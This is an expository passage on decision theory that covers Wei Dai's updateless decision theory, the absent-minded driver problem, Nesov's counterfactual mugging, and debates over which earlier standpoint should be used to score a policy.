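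*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the practical advice but treats it as a way of cooperating with one's past self, not as part of decision theory. This makes the advice easier to accept, but it may also concede that the act is irrational on its own. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, suggests a way to avoid that concession. He argues that someone who acts on a past decision is still in rational control of what she does, and isn't controlled by the decision as if by a mechanism. If decisions have this kind of rational authority, the driver may have a reason to follow his plan that his calculation on the road leaves out. But he would have that reason only because he had made a decision, so an agent that never had a chance to plan would lack it.

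### Dai's updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), LessWrong contributor Wei Dai proposed a theory that doesn't require an actual earlier decision. It describes an agent as a program that receives all its memories and observations as input and returns an act as output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program, possibly more than once. Given an input, the agent works out how the whole world program is likely to turn out for each output it could return, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. The theory later became known as updateless decision theory.

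The agent doesn't explicitly update its probabilities when it observes something. It can ignore a course of events in which it never receives its present input only if its output for that input makes no difference there. In ordinary problems this has the same effect as updating. In one of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to give the probability that the next ball is red. After one red ball is drawn, the best output is 4/9, the same as ordinary updating gives.

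In September 2009, Dai applied the theory to the absent-minded driver. He wrote the highway as a short program that calls the driver's program at each intersection with a random string as input. The average payoff is highest if the driver's program returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings, so that the driver continues with probability 2/3. The driver can do this calculation on the road as easily as in the bar.

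Dai guessed that Aumann, Hart and Perry had not recommended this because they wanted a theory that humans could accept and follow, and because the probability of being at the first intersection seemed too important to leave out. He agreed that a theory that never uses that probability is unsatisfying as an account of belief.

In Dai's first version, the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. Like linked choice, this can leave it with an inferior policy when its decisions belong to different information sets, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3. Dai corrected this in 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, presents a version in which the agent first scores every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs:

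EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here the sum covers the possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. When the agent receives an input, it returns the output that the best mapping assigns to that input. So it always chooses a whole policy, and in Example 3 it chooses (R, r).

Meacham's cohesive theory is similar to updateless decision theory, but it comes in causal and evidential versions and doesn't treat agents as programs. In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory.

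### Paying when nothing can come of it

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives an example in which planning and acting conflict even though nobody forgets anything. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks a woman for $100. On heads it gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. She first hears of this when Omega tells her the coin has landed tails and asks for the money. She will never meet Omega again.

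Before the toss, a policy of paying would have been worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing would have been worth nothing. But now that the coin has landed tails, paying only costs her $100. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential decision theorists will both refuse when Omega asks, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

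Planning and acting agree for agents with perfect recall in decision trees where each payoff depends only on the path taken. This case doesn't contradict that result, because the payoff on heads depends on what she would have done on tails.

The arguments that supported the driver's plan don't all support paying Omega.

| Argument for following the policy | Does it support paying? |
|---|---|
| She has learned nothing relevant | No, she has learned that the coin landed tails |
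| She would have bound herself to pay | Yes, binding would have been worth $4,950 before the toss |
| She can't choose differently at points she can't tell apart | No, she knows how the coin landed |
| The policy earns more over many repetitions | Yes, though Nesov says that the offer is unique |
| Her location isn't a state in Savage's sense | No, the coin's result doesn't depend on her act |
| The score avoids disputed beliefs about location | No, there is no dispute about where she is |

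One can therefore consistently think that the driver should follow his plan and that this woman should keep her $100. The arguments from binding and repetition support paying, but both require her to give weight to a possibility she knows did not happen.

Her situation changes if Omega predicts her choice by simulating her after heads and asking the simulation for $100. She then can't tell whether she is the real woman after tails or the simulation after heads. Halfers and thirders will both give each possibility a probability of 1/2, because there is one decision whichever way the coin lands, so Omega's request is no longer evidence of tails. If she cares about how much the real woman receives, paying is worth 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950, even to a causal decision theorist. A critic of policy choice can accept this and still refuse to pay when Omega predicts in some other way.

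A comment on Nesov's post gives a more familiar comparison. While you are out, a neighbour spends $100 of his own money to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery, knowing that one of them wins $10,000. He picks the wrong one. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and you may well feel you owe him the $100. But you have a long-term relationship with your neighbour and might want him to do the same again, as another commenter points out, and neither is true of Omega.

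The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version than in Nesov's original, where someone who pays after tails never gets anything back. In the symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the woman $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. If she would always pay, she gains $9,900 either way, and if she would always refuse, she gets nothing. An evidential decision theorist can pay without judging the choice from before the toss, because her choice is evidence of what she would have done on the other result. If Omega asks for $200 on tails, that evidence may be weaker because the two requests differ, but always paying still gains her $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails.

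### Choosing the earlier standpoint

Anyone who judges by the policy needs an earlier point from which to score it. For the driver, the obvious point is when he is in the bar. The exact timing doesn't matter, because he would still have scored each policy at 4p − 3p² if he had planned the trip that morning. But Nesov's woman didn't hear of the offer until the coin had landed, and newly created copies have no past at all. Cooper and colleagues allow the earlier point to be hypothetical, but then we have to say what the agent would have known at that point.

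Different answers can lead to different policies. Suppose Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, paying out if the digit is even and asking for $100 if it is odd. If the woman gives probability q to an even digit, a policy of paying has a positive score when 10,000q > 100(1 − q), or q > 1/101. Now suppose she worked out last year that this digit is odd. Two standpoints are then available from before the offer: she should pay if the policy is judged from before her calculation, when q was 1/2, but refuse if it is judged from just after, when q was 0. Nesov's coin raises the same difficulty because he says it is deterministic, so someone who knew enough could have predicted the result.

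The value of a policy can also depend on offers the agent never receives. One commenter imagines a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Suppose a box releases No-mega with probability m, and otherwise releases Omega, which tosses its coin as before. Before the box is opened, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − m) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000m, so paying is better only if m is below about 0.33. An updateless agent still has to consider m after Omega appears, because its policy also had to account for the chance of meeting No-mega.

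Meacham considers several ways to specify the initial beliefs in his theory. He finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs an agent actually had, and more attractive to use the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. But philosophers disagree about whether there is only one rational set of such beliefs. If there are several, two people with the same present beliefs and desires might rightly give Omega different answers because their initial beliefs differed.

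Forgetting can make an agent's earlier standpoint unsuitable for judging its later choices. In another of Meacham's examples, an agent knows that a coin has landed heads but will forget this before it can bet. It wants its later self to bet on heads every time, but its later self won't know the reason to. Meacham thinks this disagreement doesn't count against a decision rule, because the later self is choosing with faulty beliefs. The driver's case is different because, on the road, he hasn't forgotten anything he knew in the bar about how the trip would go.

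#### Acting on present beliefs

An agent has to act on what it believes now, so a critic can ask why it is reasonable to follow a plan that is best only by the agent's earlier beliefs. Meacham replies that a strategy specifies what to do given the agent's present beliefs, so the agent's evidence still affects what it should do. He adds that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by present beliefs, the objection assumes the theory he disputes. He prefers to compare the theories by whether their recommendations seem right.

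Some recommendations of the policy view seem wrong. Meacham imagines an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local pub but expects to start drinking if she goes. The strategy of going and not drinking has the best result. Under cohesive decision theory, she should therefore go, even though she will probably drink. A commenter on Nesov's post asked what to do if Omega asks for the murder of fifteen people, but might have explained how to build friendly AI if the coin had landed differently. Another commenter replied that he would commit the murders.

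The driver can follow his plan without acting against his present beliefs, because a causal thirder who expects to continue with probability 2/3 has no reason to change his present action. Nesov's woman, however, has to pay $100 while believing that paying will bring her nothing.
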